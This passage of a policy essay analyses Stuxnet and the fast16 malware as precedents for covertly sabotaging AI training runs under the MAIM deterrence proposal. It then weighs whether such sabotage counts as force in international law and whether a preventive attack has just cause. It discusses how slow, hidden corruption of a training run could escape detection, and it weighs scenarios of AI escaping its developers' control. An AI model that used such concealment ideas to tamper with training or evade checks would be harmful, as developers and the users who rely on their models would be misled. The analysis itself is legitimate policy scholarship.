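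Langner thinks that contractors at Natanz carried Stuxnet to their other customers, whose contractors passed it on in turn. He rejects the popular account that a programming error let it escape, because an infected controller did not contain the part of the worm that spreads. Since the worm reported the addresses of infected computers to its makers, he believes that they expected this spread and accepted it. The makers did lose control when Iran cut the connection to their servers in August 2010, and they had never had any means of removing the code from infected controllers. If Iran had offered to stop enriching in return for an end to the sabotage, the makers could have kept their side of the bargain only by telling Iran what to delete.

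The evidence that the United States and Israel were behind Stuxnet comes largely from journalism. In June 2012 the *New York Times* reporter David Sanger described it as their joint work, part of an operation called Olympic Games. His account purportedly rests on current and former American, European and Israeli officials (Middleton 2016, *Stuxnet*), and neither government has confirmed it. A year before Sanger's report, Gary Samore, the White House coordinator for weapons of mass destruction, told American public television that he was glad the Iranians were having trouble with their centrifuges.

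Langner suggests that some of the attackers may not have minded discovery, because it let them show the world what a superpower could do with software. He points to the number of senior officials who seem to have been eager to tell Sanger about the operation. His suggestion is a guess, and officials boast to reporters for many reasons. It would explain why a careful first version was followed by one that was easier to detect, but so would impatience.

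### A tool that corrupted calculations

A training run is a calculation. Unlike Stuxnet, an older piece of malware called fast16 apparently tampered with calculations. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes it in *fast16* (2026) and dates its main parts to 2005. The malware altered certain programs as the computer loaded them, adding arithmetic that slightly changed their results. It could also spread across the local network, so a scientist who repeated a suspect calculation on another computer there would probably get the same wrong answer.

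SentinelLABS had to infer the targets by searching software from the period for matches to fast16's 101 rules. Fewer than ten files matched two or more rules, and the best matches were precision programs for engineering and simulation. One was LS-DYNA, which engineers use to model crashes and which has also come up in public reporting on Iranian research relevant to nuclear weapons. The name fast16 had already appeared in files leaked in 2017 from the US National Security Agency (NSA). They included a list of instructions for the agency's hackers on how to react to software they might find on a target's computer, and the entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on".

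This suggests that the NSA knew about fast16 and did not want its hackers to interfere with it, but it does not prove that the agency wrote it. The security expert Bruce Schneier is more confident. In *Fast16 Malware* (2026), he calls the malware almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American, and states that it was deployed against Iran. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) separately examined the inserted mathematics and found it tailored to a very specific purpose, but treated an Iranian target only as plausible. SentinelLABS identified no victim and no spoiled result. So somebody with considerable resources thought this kind of sabotage worth developing in 2005, but there is no evidence that it ever delayed anyone's research.

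It stayed hidden even though somebody had uploaded its main component to a public malware database nearly ten years before SentinelLABS published its analysis. In 2026 almost no antivirus program flagged it. In July 2026 SentinelLABS announced that it had turned the investigation into a test of whether AI models could carry out the same analysis by themselves. If they learn to do it well, saboteurs may have less time before someone finds their tools.

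### The comparison with a training run

Ordinary failures would hide sabotage of either centrifuges or an AI training run. Engineers at Natanz were so used to broken centrifuges that official photographs of President Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008 show two marked as out of service on a control-room screen. Failing chips and unpredictable results give similar cover in a training run. But sabotage can pass for an accident only if it does no more damage than ordinary failures would, which is why the version of Stuxnet that raised the pressure inside centrifuges limited the damage it did. A hacker who made a model slightly worse might never be noticed and achieve very little, but ruining the model would prompt an investigation.

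Fast16 had an advantage that a saboteur of AI would lack, because a state that can't test a nuclear device has little to compare a simulation with except another simulation. An AI developer can test the model directly. But repeating a large training run on separate machines to check the result would cost as much as the original run, so developers can repeat only parts of it. Slow corruption that harms a few abilities the developer doesn't test would be the hardest to find.

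The analogy is weakest on physical damage. Stuxnet broke rotors, and Iran had to manufacture new ones. Corrupting a training run wastes time and electricity but leaves the chips, the building and the engineers' knowledge intact. An attack on a data centre's cooling or power supply would be much more like Stuxnet, since it would also work through industrial controllers. Langner warned that power plants and other civilian facilities use standard control equipment from a handful of suppliers, which makes them easier targets than Natanz. But Hendrycks and colleagues class attacks on cooling and power as overt. The covert sabotage they need a precedent for looks more like fast16, whose effects nobody has established.

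Stuxnet also took an unusual amount of intelligence gathering. Falliere and colleagues estimated that it may have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting testers and managers, and they thought someone might have had to enter the premises of two companies to steal the certificates. Langner argues that the attackers must have tested it on a working copy of an Iranian centrifuge bank, filled with real uranium gas. If Natanz was the target, the attackers knew details of its equipment that the IAEA did not.

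Such knowledge goes out of date. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each bank, which would have made the pressure attack useless. AI developers change their code far more often than Iran changed its centrifuge layout, so a plan that fits one training run may not fit the next. But AI companies use many of the same chips and software tools as everybody else, and a saboteur could rehearse on a small model for much less than an enrichment plant costs. The results might mislead the saboteur, though, because large runs have faults that small ones don't.

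A delay matters more when the victim is in a hurry. In Langner's reading, Iran was not rushing to build a bomb and could absorb the loss. In AI, where the leaders are only months apart, even a short delay might change who is ahead. This is the best reason to think sabotage would matter more in AI than it did at Natanz.

A lasting delay may also be harder to cause in an AI project. Suppose that a developer saves a copy of its model every day, and that a hacker starts to corrupt the training. If the engineers notice after eight weeks, they lose eight weeks of work, plus the time needed to find a clean copy, but if they notice after two days, they lose only two days. The length of the delay depends mostly on how long the interference stays hidden. A broken centrifuge, by contrast, has to be replaced however quickly the engineers notice the damage.

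Iran could replace the centrifuges it lost because it had planned for breakage. In the summer of 2010 it was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. Langner therefore doubts that destroying every running centrifuge at once would have delayed Iran by more than the two years he attributes to Stuxnet, and he notes that Pakistan still got its bomb after an earthquake in 1981 destroyed 4,000 of its centrifuges. An AI company's reserves are the saved copies of its model and whatever computing power it can take from other work. A company with several data centres could restart quickly, while one that had committed all its chips to a single training run would have to choose between repeating the run and starting on the next model. In either case, the saboteur would probably have to attack again, and the company's engineers would now know what to look for.

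Sabotaging an AI project could harm third parties more than Stuxnet did, even if it infected fewer computers. If hackers tampered with software that many laboratories share, they might damage universities, other companies and their own country's projects. If they hid the damage too well, the developer could release the flawed model to perhaps a hundred million customers, and hospitals or banks might rely on it without knowing that a foreign government had weakened it. Iran had no comparable customers for its enriched uranium.

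### Secrecy and the rules Iran had accepted

Stuxnet's makers gave Iran no warning and, in Langner's interpretation, wanted Iranian engineers to blame their own incompetence. If the worm had worked perfectly, Iran would have known only that its centrifuges kept breaking, and other governments considering enrichment would have learned nothing. The operation aimed to deny Iran success without openly threatening it, whereas MAIM depends on rivals knowing about the threat before they begin.

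The discovery of Stuxnet showed Iran and everyone else what hackers could do, but Iran continued its nuclear programme. Its stockpile and number of centrifuges kept growing until November 2013, when it agreed in negotiations with the United States and five other powers to freeze parts of the programme for a time. Stuxnet was not an attempt at deterrence, so defenders of MAIM can fairly say that its failure to deter counts for little against them. It also gives them little support, because it is evidence that a state can secretly damage a well-guarded project but doesn't show whether fear of such damage would make a government give one up.

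Iran was also under legal obligations that no AI developer has. It had ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, which commits it not to seek nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA verify that its nuclear material stays in peaceful use. From 2006 the UN Security Council also required it to suspend enrichment, and repeated the demand in resolutions 1737, 1747 and 1803. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, were analysing an IAEA report on Iran's compliance with those resolutions when they asked whether Stuxnet had caused an unexplained halt in enrichment at Natanz. Iran answered that its programme was peaceful and that the treaty protected its right to enrich, but it was still defying a demand from the body that the UN Charter makes responsible for international peace. The resolutions imposed sanctions and authorised nobody to sabotage the plant,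 so they don't settle whether Stuxnet was lawful.

No treaty or Security Council resolution forbids a state from training a powerful model or letting AI systems design their successors. A government that sabotaged such work would be enforcing a limit it had set itself, and its own companies may well be doing the same work. Iran could also complain of a double standard, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States keep nuclear weapons, but Iran accepted those terms when it joined. The United States and China have no similar agreement about AI.

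Secrecy is a bigger problem for MAIM than it was for Stuxnet's makers because there is no rule about which AI work is prohibited. When the worm came to light, Iran knew which activity had provoked it, because the Security Council had been demanding for four years that it stop enriching uranium. An AI company that found a hacker in its training run would have no such demand to explain the attack.

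## Which acts of sabotage count as force under international law

No treaty limits AI development, but a government that sabotages another state's AI development may still break international law. Officials often describe covert operations as "below the threshold", usually meaning the threshold of armed attack. An operation can stay below that threshold and still breach the victim's sovereignty, intervene unlawfully in its affairs or use force against it. Each violation has its own legal test, and the victim's lawful responses depend on which one the saboteur has committed.

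### Sovereignty and intervention

A state that sends agents into another country to wreck a laboratory plainly breaches that country's sovereignty, its authority over its own territory. Governments disagree about whether hacking the laboratory from abroad does too. The African Union (2024) holds in its common position on cyberspace that any unauthorised access by one state to computers in another is unlawful, however little harm it does. It argues that requiring a minimum of harm would favour the most technically powerful states and invite abuse. France similarly said in 2019 that any unauthorised penetration of French systems may breach its sovereignty.

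The United States is more permissive. In 2016 Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that remote operations on devices abroad are not unlawful in themselves, particularly if they have little or no effect (Visek 2024, *International Law and Cyberspace*). Britain goes further. Its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said in 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty applied to cyber operations, so an operation short of force would be unlawful only if it amounted to intervention.

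The test for intervention comes from a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States for supporting the Contra rebels. In its 1986 judgment, the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held that intervention is wrongful when one state coerces another over matters that each state may decide for itself, such as its economic system or foreign policy. The court found that the United States had used force by arming and training the rebels, but that funding them was intervention and not a use of force.

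Whether to build advanced AI seems to be each state's own decision, and China insists that it is. *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, announces a paper asserting every country's right to choose its own path of AI development.

Coercion is harder to establish. The African Union defines it as a policy designed to restrain a foreign state's will, and includes failed attempts. Under that definition, a state that sabotages a project to make a rival government abandon it is coercing that government. Coercion is less clear if the state secretly spoils a model and hopes nobody notices, because the rival government doesn't know it is under any pressure.

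MAIM depends on deterrence, and sabotage deters only if the rival knows about it. But the more clearly a state explains why it attacked a project, the more the attack looks like unlawful intervention. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend using the threat of sabotage as "leverage" to demand inspections, which comes close to the African Union's definition of coercion.

### How lawyers recognise force

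The UN Charter forbids force without defining it. When states drafted the Charter in 1945, they rejected a proposal to include economic coercion in the ban, so sanctions that ruin an industry are not force. The Charter doesn't define an armed attack either. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice used the "scale and effects" of an act to distinguish an armed attack, the gravest form of force, from a "mere frontier incident". The Court didn't say how much death or damage was enough.

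The best-known attempt to apply these rules to hacking is the Tallinn Manual, which NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia commissioned from an international group of lawyers. It was published in 2013, and a second group expanded it in 2017 as Tallinn Manual 2.0. Neither edition binds any government. Both groups used scale and effects to identify force as well as armed attack. In their view, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. Injuring people or damaging objects is enough unless the harm is trivial, but causing mere inconvenience is never enough.

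For the cases in between, the experts relied on factors that the project's director, Michael Schmitt, had proposed in 1999. He lists them in the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds*. They are how severe, immediate and direct the consequences are, how deeply the attacker intruded, how easily the damage can be measured, and whether states normally regard that kind of act as lawful. The experts added several more, including the operation's military character, how closely a state was involved, and whether the target was critical infrastructure. Schmitt's factors help predict how governments will react to an operation. They are not legal requirements, and there is no formula for weighing them.

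### Experts and governments on Stuxnet

The experts behind the first Tallinn Manual agreed unanimously that Stuxnet was an act of force, Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013). The worm had destroyed centrifuges, and destroying them by hand would also have been a use of force. The experts disagreed about whether the damage was grave enough to count as an armed attack. Some thought it was, unless Stuxnet's makers could show they were defending themselves against an imminent Iranian attack.

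Governments have said much less. The law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen observe in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* that no state, including Iran, has publicly claimed that Stuxnet was a use of force. This silence weakens the experts' verdict, because customary international law comes from what states do and accept as binding, while experts can only interpret it. But it doesn't show that governments think the operation was lawful. Iran had reasons to play down the damage, and a state that wants to run similar operations has little reason to condemn this one.

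### Classifying the measures on the escalation ladder

MAIM's escalation ladder puts covert acts below overt ones. Lawyers classify the same acts mainly by the damage each one causes, which produces a different order.

Stealing model weights is espionage. It leaves the owner's property intact and coerces nobody, so it is not a use of force and ordinarily not intervention either. The African Union and France would probably call it a breach of sovereignty. Britain would not, and the United States would probably agree with Britain.

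Hendrycks and colleagues place cyberattacks that make chips fail more often on the same rung of the escalation ladder as the theft of model weights. If the chips only stop until someone restarts them, the attack is a disruption and probably not force. If they burn out, the attacker has damaged physical objects, as Stuxnet's makers did. Stuxnet destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so destroying the same number would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Lawyers who classified Stuxnet as force would find it hard to classify such an attack differently. Disguising the damage as ordinary wear would make it harder for the victim to complain but wouldn't change the attack's legal category.

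Deleting a developer's code is on the next rung up, among the overt attacks, but it is probably less serious in law than secretly burning out chips because it causes no physical damage. A government that climbed the ladder could therefore use force, in the legal sense, before it reached the overt rung.

Whether an attack on cooling counts as force depends on what happens to the machines. If they shut down safely, the owner loses time and money. CCDCOE, the NATO centre that commissioned the Tallinn Manual, considers a comparable case in *Cyber operation against the power grid* and treats the lack of destruction as a strong reason not to call it an armed attack. It notes that some of the Tallinn experts would count severe disruption of critical infrastructure as an armed attack even if nothing breaks. If the chips overheat and fail, the operation is probably force under the ordinary test.

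Attacking the power supply is riskier, since the plant that powers a data centre may also power a hospital. The Tallinn experts agreed that all reasonably foreseeable consequences count, and most thought the attacker's intentions were irrelevant. On the majority's view, a state that killed patients by cutting power to a data centre could not defend itself by saying it only meant to stop an AI model.

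Destroying a data centre with missiles is a use of force under any interpretation and almost certainly an armed attack, even if the building is empty and belongs to a private company. Iran used drones to hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and a strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* examines the rules that apply once fighting has started, not whether Iran was entitled to use force. It says that Iran's bombardment of the two countries, which included these strikes, undoubtedly began an international armed conflict with each of them.

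### A ruined training run with no physical damage

Secretly degrading a training run is the hardest act on the ladder to classify. Suppose government hackers corrupt a run that cost a billion dollars, and two months later the company discovers that its model is useless, although every chip still works.

This is probably not force under the American test. Harold Koh, Egan's predecessor, said in 2012 that the United States would likely view cyber activities as force if they directly cause death, injury or significant destruction. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2023) repeats his examples of a nuclear meltdown, flooding from an opened dam, and plane crashes. The legal study *Elements of Use of Force* similarly concludes that an act which damages something other than a person or an object is likely to fall outside Article 2(4). Corn and Jensen considered a case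 in which hackers corrupt China's AI training data, and also thought it unlikely to be force.

Schmitt's factors give a more mixed result. The hackers worked for a state, intruded deeply and caused the harm directly. If the armed forces had ordered the model, the operation would also have a military character. But the effects took two months to appear. The company can add up its wasted computing time but can't prove how good the model would have been. Severity matters most, and the only harm here is financial.

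The hackers arguably destroyed an object, the model, just as someone who burned the only copy of an engineer's drawings would have destroyed property. Lawyers already disagree about whether data counts as an object in wartime, as Just Security notes. But if data counted as an object under Article 2(4), deleting a foreign government's spreadsheet would damage an object, and few states with active intelligence services are likely to want that rule.

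Some European governments are more willing to count non-physical harm. France doesn't rule out treating an operation without physical effects as force, and in 2019 it said significant economic damage could make a cyberattack an armed attack. Norway thinks sabotage of a state's financial system may be force if it causes widespread economic effects. The Dutch government accepts the Tallinn factors, but told parliament in 2019 that there was no international consensus on whether a cyberattack with grave but non-physical consequences could be an armed attack. Britain says only that an operation's scale and effects must be equivalent to those of an armed attack by physical means.

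A single ruined run would probably fail even the French and Norwegian tests, because both governments have in mind damage to whole sectors of an economy. A billion dollars is about 0.003% of what the American economy produces in a year. The answer might change if news of the sabotage set off a stock market crash. The first group of Tallinn experts considered a hypothetical cyberattack that crashes the New York Stock Exchange, and could not agree whether financial loss on that scale would make it an armed attack.

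So the hackers have most likely not used force. Governments that recognise sovereignty as a rule would say the hackers had breached it, and the hackers have committed unlawful intervention if they aimed to make the other government change course. Corn and Jensen conclude that carefully designed sabotage of China's AI data might break no rule of international law, but they test it only for force and intervention. Under the African Union's view of sovereignty, any secret operation inside Chinese computers would breach China's sovereignty.

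Governments are far from settling these questions. More than 100 states have published legal positions on cyberspace, individually or through a regional body, according to the European Union. Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea published theirs shortly before a round of UN talks in July 2025, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. But many of these positions leave the difficult cases open. Schmitt found in 2022 that most states had not said where they set the threshold for force. In July 2026, Switzerland spoke for 33 states, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). It said that important questions remained open and asked for structured talks on sovereignty, intervention, force and self-defence.

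China also urged the UN in 2019 to be cautious about applying the law on the use of force to cyberspace. The two states most likely to sabotage each other's AI projects therefore disagree about how far the rules apply, as well as where the thresholds lie.

### Whether a state may announce the escalation ladder

Article 2(4) also forbids states from threatening force. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice explained that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be. A state may threaten to defend itself if attacked, because self-defence would be lawful.

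The Tallinn experts applied the ban on threats of force to cyber operations. In their view, a state makes a threat when its leader announces that it will use its capabilities for an unlawful attack, even if the announcement is conditional, but not when it merely acquires those capabilities. A government that quietly aimed missiles at a rival's data centres would therefore not yet have broken this rule. Announcing that it would fire them if the rival began an intelligence recursion would break the rule, unless the strike would be lawful. That would be true even if the threat worked and the government never fired a missile.

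Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage the other's projects to be "common knowledge". A government could reduce its legal risk by announcing only the milder measures. Spoiling a training run is probably not force, so threatening to do it is probably not a threat of force, although the African Union holds that threats of intervention can be coercion. But a determined rival might ignore these threats. The government could instead hint at missile strikes without promising them, but it would then lose the clarity that was supposed to make the escalation ladder safe.

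The ban on threats is less strict in practice than it sounds. In the Nicaragua case, the Court declined to treat American military exercises near Nicaragua's border as an unlawful threat. In a 1996 opinion, it avoided ruling on the policy of nuclear deterrence and could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defence, when its survival was at stake. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its own independence might cite that opinion, but it would still have to show that it was acting in self-defence.

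### Possible legal excuses

Self-defence requires an armed attack, but most of the first group of Tallinn experts accepted that a state may act before one if the attacker has clearly committed itself to attacking and the state is in its "last feasible window of opportunity" to defend itself. That window may open immediately before the attack or, in some cases, long before it. Advocates of MAIM could argue that the last opportunity to resist a superintelligence comes before anyone finishes building it. But training a model does not commit a government to attacking anyone, so this argument meets only one of the two conditions. The experts rejected preventive strikes against a state that lacks either the means or the intention to attack. Corn and Jensen apply similar reasoning to China, and find it extremely unlikely that developing AI would amount to an armed attack, or an imminent one, on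 the United States.

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take to make another state stop breaking international law. Anyone who defends sabotage as a countermeasure therefore has to explain how the rival broke the law by building AI. Training a powerful model breaks no treaty, and Corn and Jensen think AI research doesn't usually amount to intervention either. If the rival hacked foreign laboratories to obtain its model, that might be a breach, at least for governments that regard unauthorised access as a violation of sovereignty. The breach would justify a proportionate response to the hacking, but wouldn't in itself justify stopping the rival's AI research.

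A more ambitious argument is that a government might breach its duty not to let its territory be used to harm other states if it allows a company to start a recursion nobody can control. But on the African Union's account, the duty applies when a state knows, or should know, that someone is using computers on its territory for an unlawful act. That would cover an escaped AI attacking foreign power grids, but not a training run that might one day produce such an AI, so other states would gain the right to take countermeasures too late to prevent the disaster.

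Covert sabotage is also hard to justify as a countermeasure. A state taking countermeasures must normally first call on the other state to stop its violation, and should choose reversible measures where it can. Britain doesn't accept that it must always give notice, since doing so could expose secret capabilities. On the prevailing view, countermeasures may not involve force, so they wouldn't justify destroying chips or buildings even if the other conditions were met.

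Necessity better fits the dangers MAIM is meant to prevent because it doesn't require the other state to have done anything wrong, and a rival could lose control of its AI without intending to attack anyone. A state may plead necessity if its act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger and didn't seriously impair an essential interest of the other state.

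In the closest precedent, Hungary pleaded necessity for abandoning its share of a joint dam project on the Danube, saying that the dams threatened its environment and water supply. The International Court of Justice rejected the plea in 1997 because the dangers were too uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with them. The Court accepted that a distant danger might count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. Superintelligence falls far short of that standard, because experts disagree widely about whether and when it will arrive. The Court also objected that Hungary had helped create the situation, and the same objection applies to any government whose own companies are in the AI race. Finally, lawyers doubt whether necessity can ever excuse force.

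A state can consent to an act that would otherwise breach international law. If two governments agreed to the joint off-switches that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, either could halt a project on the agreed terms without any other legal justification. The UN Security Council can also authorise force, or cyber operations short of force, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution against themselves.

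### What the victim may do in return

A victim of sabotage short of force may respond with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats or restricting trade where no treaty forbids it. It may also be able to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts excused as a response to another state's unlawful act. The saboteur lacked this excuse, but the victim may have it because ruining its training run was unlawful, at least on the African Union's view. The victim might, for example, interrupt one of the saboteur's AI projects until the interference stopped. It must first identify the right state, since retaliating against an innocent one would itself be wrongful.

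If the sabotage was force but not an armed attack, most governments think the victim may respond only with measures short of force. An armed attack permits force in self-defence as long as the response is necessary and proportionate. The response needn't take the same form as the attack, so a state may answer a cyberattack with missiles if nothing milder would stop it. A victim that discovers the damage months after the operation has ended may use force only if it reasonably expects further attacks. Otherwise its use of force would be retaliation, which the law doesn't allow.

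The United States holds that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right of self-defence, so it recognises no gap between force and armed attack. Schmitt calls this position unique and harder to support than the majority's. If Chinese hackers burned out a few thousand chips in Texas, most governments might call it a use of force but say that the United States had to respond without force. Washington would claim the right to respond with force, though only as much as it needed to stop the attack. By the same reasoning, the United States would have to concede that China could respond with force if American hackers burned out chips in China.

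The first group of Tallinn experts agreed that a victim may treat a series of related operations by the same attacker as one armed attack if together they are grave enough. A saboteur who wanted to stop an AI project would probably have to keep attacking it, and each attack that damaged equipment or endangered people would strengthen the victim's case for responding with force.

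## Whether a rival's AI project is a just cause for attack

International law gives a state almost no right to attack an AI project that has harmed nobody, because self-defence requires an armed attack or at least an imminent one. But the philosopher Randall Dipert argues in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War* (2006) that the legal status of preventive war has no clear moral implications by itself. Philosophers ask instead whether the attacker has a just cause, meaning a wrong or a threat grave enough to justify force. They developed this idea for wars, but a state also needs a justification for ruining a foreign laboratory's work.

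### The case for calling sabotage self-defence

RAND's Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, called the threat to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the phrase better describes the bid for dominance, and that Rehman et al. have mistaken self-defence for aggression. In their view, pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and sabotage can be a proportionate response.

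An act can be unilateral and coercive and still be right, as when a woman wrestles a knife from an attacker. But calling the sabotage of a rival's AI project self-defence assumes that the project is already something like an attack, which is the point in dispute.

One argument for sabotage is that a government wrongs other people as soon as it starts an intelligence recursion without a reliable way to control the result, so a saboteur is stopping a wrong that has already begun. Suppose a man points a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and she never finds out, but he has still wronged her, because he had no right to gamble with her life. Anyone who saw him raise the gun would have been justified in knocking it out of his hand. The government is gambling with everybody's life, and if the gamble succeeds, it may gain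 the power to disarm and rule other nations without their consent. Neither a catastrophe nor that kind of domination could be undone, so on this argument other states have to act beforehand, and spoiling a computation is a fairly gentle way to do so.

Criminal law offers some support for treating a rival's AI project as a just cause. In *The Preventive Use of Force*, Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2004) draw on the law of conspiracy, under which people who plan a murder can be guilty before they have hurt anyone. But an AI company intends to sell a product, not to kill anyone, so the charge against it has to be recklessness. People routinely impose risks on each other. Drivers endanger pedestrians, who accept this because the risk is small, nearly everyone benefits from transport, and drivers must obey rules and carry insurance. No such rules bind governments racing to build superintelligence,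 so the charge of recklessness is serious if the risk is large.

Nobody knows how large the risk from a rival's AI project is, and multiplying a guess by the number of people alive can justify almost anything. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, and a one-in-a-million chance still amounts to 8,000. If those averages were enough to justify an attack, a state would be justified in bombing any virus laboratory with a remote chance of starting a fatal pandemic. The argument from recklessness therefore needs good evidence that the risk is substantial.

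### How near the danger has to be

The traditional test for striking first comes from a dispute between Britain and the United States. In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River at night and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later told Britain it had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

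Buchanan and Keohane note that people usually call an attack imminent when missiles are already in flight or when armies have mobilised with apparently aggressive intent. An unfinished AI model is not an imminent threat in this sense, since a training run lasts weeks or months and rival states have plenty of time to deliberate. Hendrycks and Khoja expect powerful states to regard a rival that alone has superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence, but under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) they would have to act before the rival had it.

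The *Caroline* test assumes that a state which waits will still be able to defend itself. That was true of Britain in 1837, but might not be true of a state whose rival had invented weapons the state couldn't counter. Dipert argues that how soon an attack will come matters mostly because evidence of an attack tomorrow is usually better than evidence of an attack in five years. If a state could be sure of the distant attack, he sees no reason why it should have to let its enemy strike first.

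Dipert imagines a neighbour who has attacked your family before and has sworn to do it again. No police will help. You learn that he has received a mortar you can't defend against, but you don't know when he will use it. Dipert thinks you may attack him first if you have good reason to believe he will attack. He would allow a nation to do the same only if it faces a substantial threat to its existence, an unjustified attack will eventually come, and waiting for it would seriously increase the risk. The government must also have strong, objective grounds for believing each of these things.

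A rival's AI project is more like a workshop than like the mortar. The neighbour could use the workshop to make a mortar, a wheelchair or a better lawnmower, and he may not have decided which. A state that sabotages the project has to predict what the model will be able to do and how its owner will use it. Even if it predicts the model's abilities correctly, it could be wrong about the use.

Michael Walzer proposed a less demanding standard in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that a state may strike first when it faces a "sufficient threat", even if no attack is imminent. The enemy must show an intention to injure and be preparing actively enough to make that intention dangerous, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. He thought Israel's strike on Egypt in 1967 met this standard.

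An approaching recursion might meet the condition about waiting, because the rival's advantage could grow every week. Whether the rival is preparing for war is arguable, since nobody can say how much of an AI programme serves that purpose. Intention is the hardest to show. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an American government plan that calls it "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win the AI race, and a congressional commission's proposal for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Chinese officials have reason to find these documents alarming. But a government can want to win a race without wanting to attack the losers, and Walzer did not accept a neighbour's growing power as a sufficient threat by itself.

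Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no state can trust its rivals' promises. That is a good reason to seek guarantees, but it isn't evidence that a rival will attack. The political scientist James Fearon also doubts that the losers of an AI race would be at the winner's mercy. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that even very capable AI could not guarantee a successful first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could never rehearse the strike in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys and move its weapons unpredictably. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders may attack because they fear such a strike, whether or not it is possible. This fear helps to predict preventive attacks, but it can justify them only if the leaders have good grounds for it.

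### Domination and loss of control

A superintelligence that obeys its owner gives other states a different moral complaint from one that escapes control, though MAIM treats them as two versions of the same danger.

The complaint about domination is that the owner will use a system it controls to subjugate others. A people has a right not to be conquered, but not a right for its country to remain a great power. Delaney's estimate of whether China will expect to be disempowered counts either the removal of the Communist Party from power or the loss of China's great-power status as disempowerment. Of these, only forcible removal of the Party would clearly be a wrong that China could defend itself against. Britain lost its position as the leading power partly because the American economy outgrew its own, but this would not have given it just cause to attack American factories.

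The danger also depends on the gap between the two countries' AI, which can widen because one side speeds up or because the other slows down. If China neglected AI for five years and fell far behind, it would be in more danger even though the United States had done nothing new to it.

The objection that a rival might lose control of its AI doesn't depend on hostile intent, because loss of control might kill everyone, including the rival's own citizens and allies. Hendrycks and Khoja note that even allies of a state attempting a recursion would have good reason for grave concern. Philosophers disagree about whether a danger without malice can justify force. David Luban, in *Preventive War* (2004), excludes threats whose gravity doesn't come from the target's intentional acts, because otherwise a doctrine of preventive war would justify too many wars. Dipert thinks that the right to fight back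 doesn't depend on an enemy's motive, and that nobody in war deserves to be attacked anyway, because only the threat matters.

Luban's exclusion makes sense for a country whose failing hospitals might let an epidemic spread abroad. A reckless AI project is different because somebody decides to run it. The owner doesn't intend the disaster, just as a drunk driver doesn't intend to hit anyone, but both choose to take the risk. If a government knew that it might lose control of a recursion and started it anyway, other states would have a stronger complaint against it than against one that was merely ahead.

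A state may fear that a rival will lose control of its AI or use it for conquest. The rival could reduce the first danger by making the AI more obedient, but that would also make it more useful for conquest. A government that doesn't distinguish between the two dangers can therefore always find a reason to attack. It can call the project reckless until the rival learns to control its AI, then call it a bid for dominance. A state with an honest complaint would say which danger it had in mind and what the rival could do about it.

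### When the accuser is racing too

The United States and China would probably both be racing to build superintelligence while threatening each other's projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes MAIM but, in Mazarr's summary, also recommends competing hard enough that others don't reach superintelligence first. One could reply that staying competitive is different from bidding for dominance, but a rival may find it hard to see the difference.

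Hypocrisy doesn't make every intervention wrong. A drunk driver who takes another drunk driver's keys may save a pedestrian's life, and the pedestrian has no reason to object. But if he then drives home drunk, he can hardly claim he acted out of concern for pedestrians.

Suppose two states each run a project with a 10% chance of escaping control and killing everyone, and the two risks are independent. The chance that at least one project escapes is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If one state sabotages the other's project and continues its own, the chance falls to 10%, which makes the rest of the world safer. But the rival could achieve the same reduction by sabotaging the first state's project, so the calculation doesn't determine which state should be allowed to keep taking the risk.

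The racing state's case is weaker if it complains about domination. If it disables its only serious competitor and continues its own project, it moves closer to the monopoly on power that it accuses the competitor of seeking. Under Hendrycks and Khoja's argument, its sabotage would then be part of a bid for dominance, and other states could claim a right to sabotage it in return.

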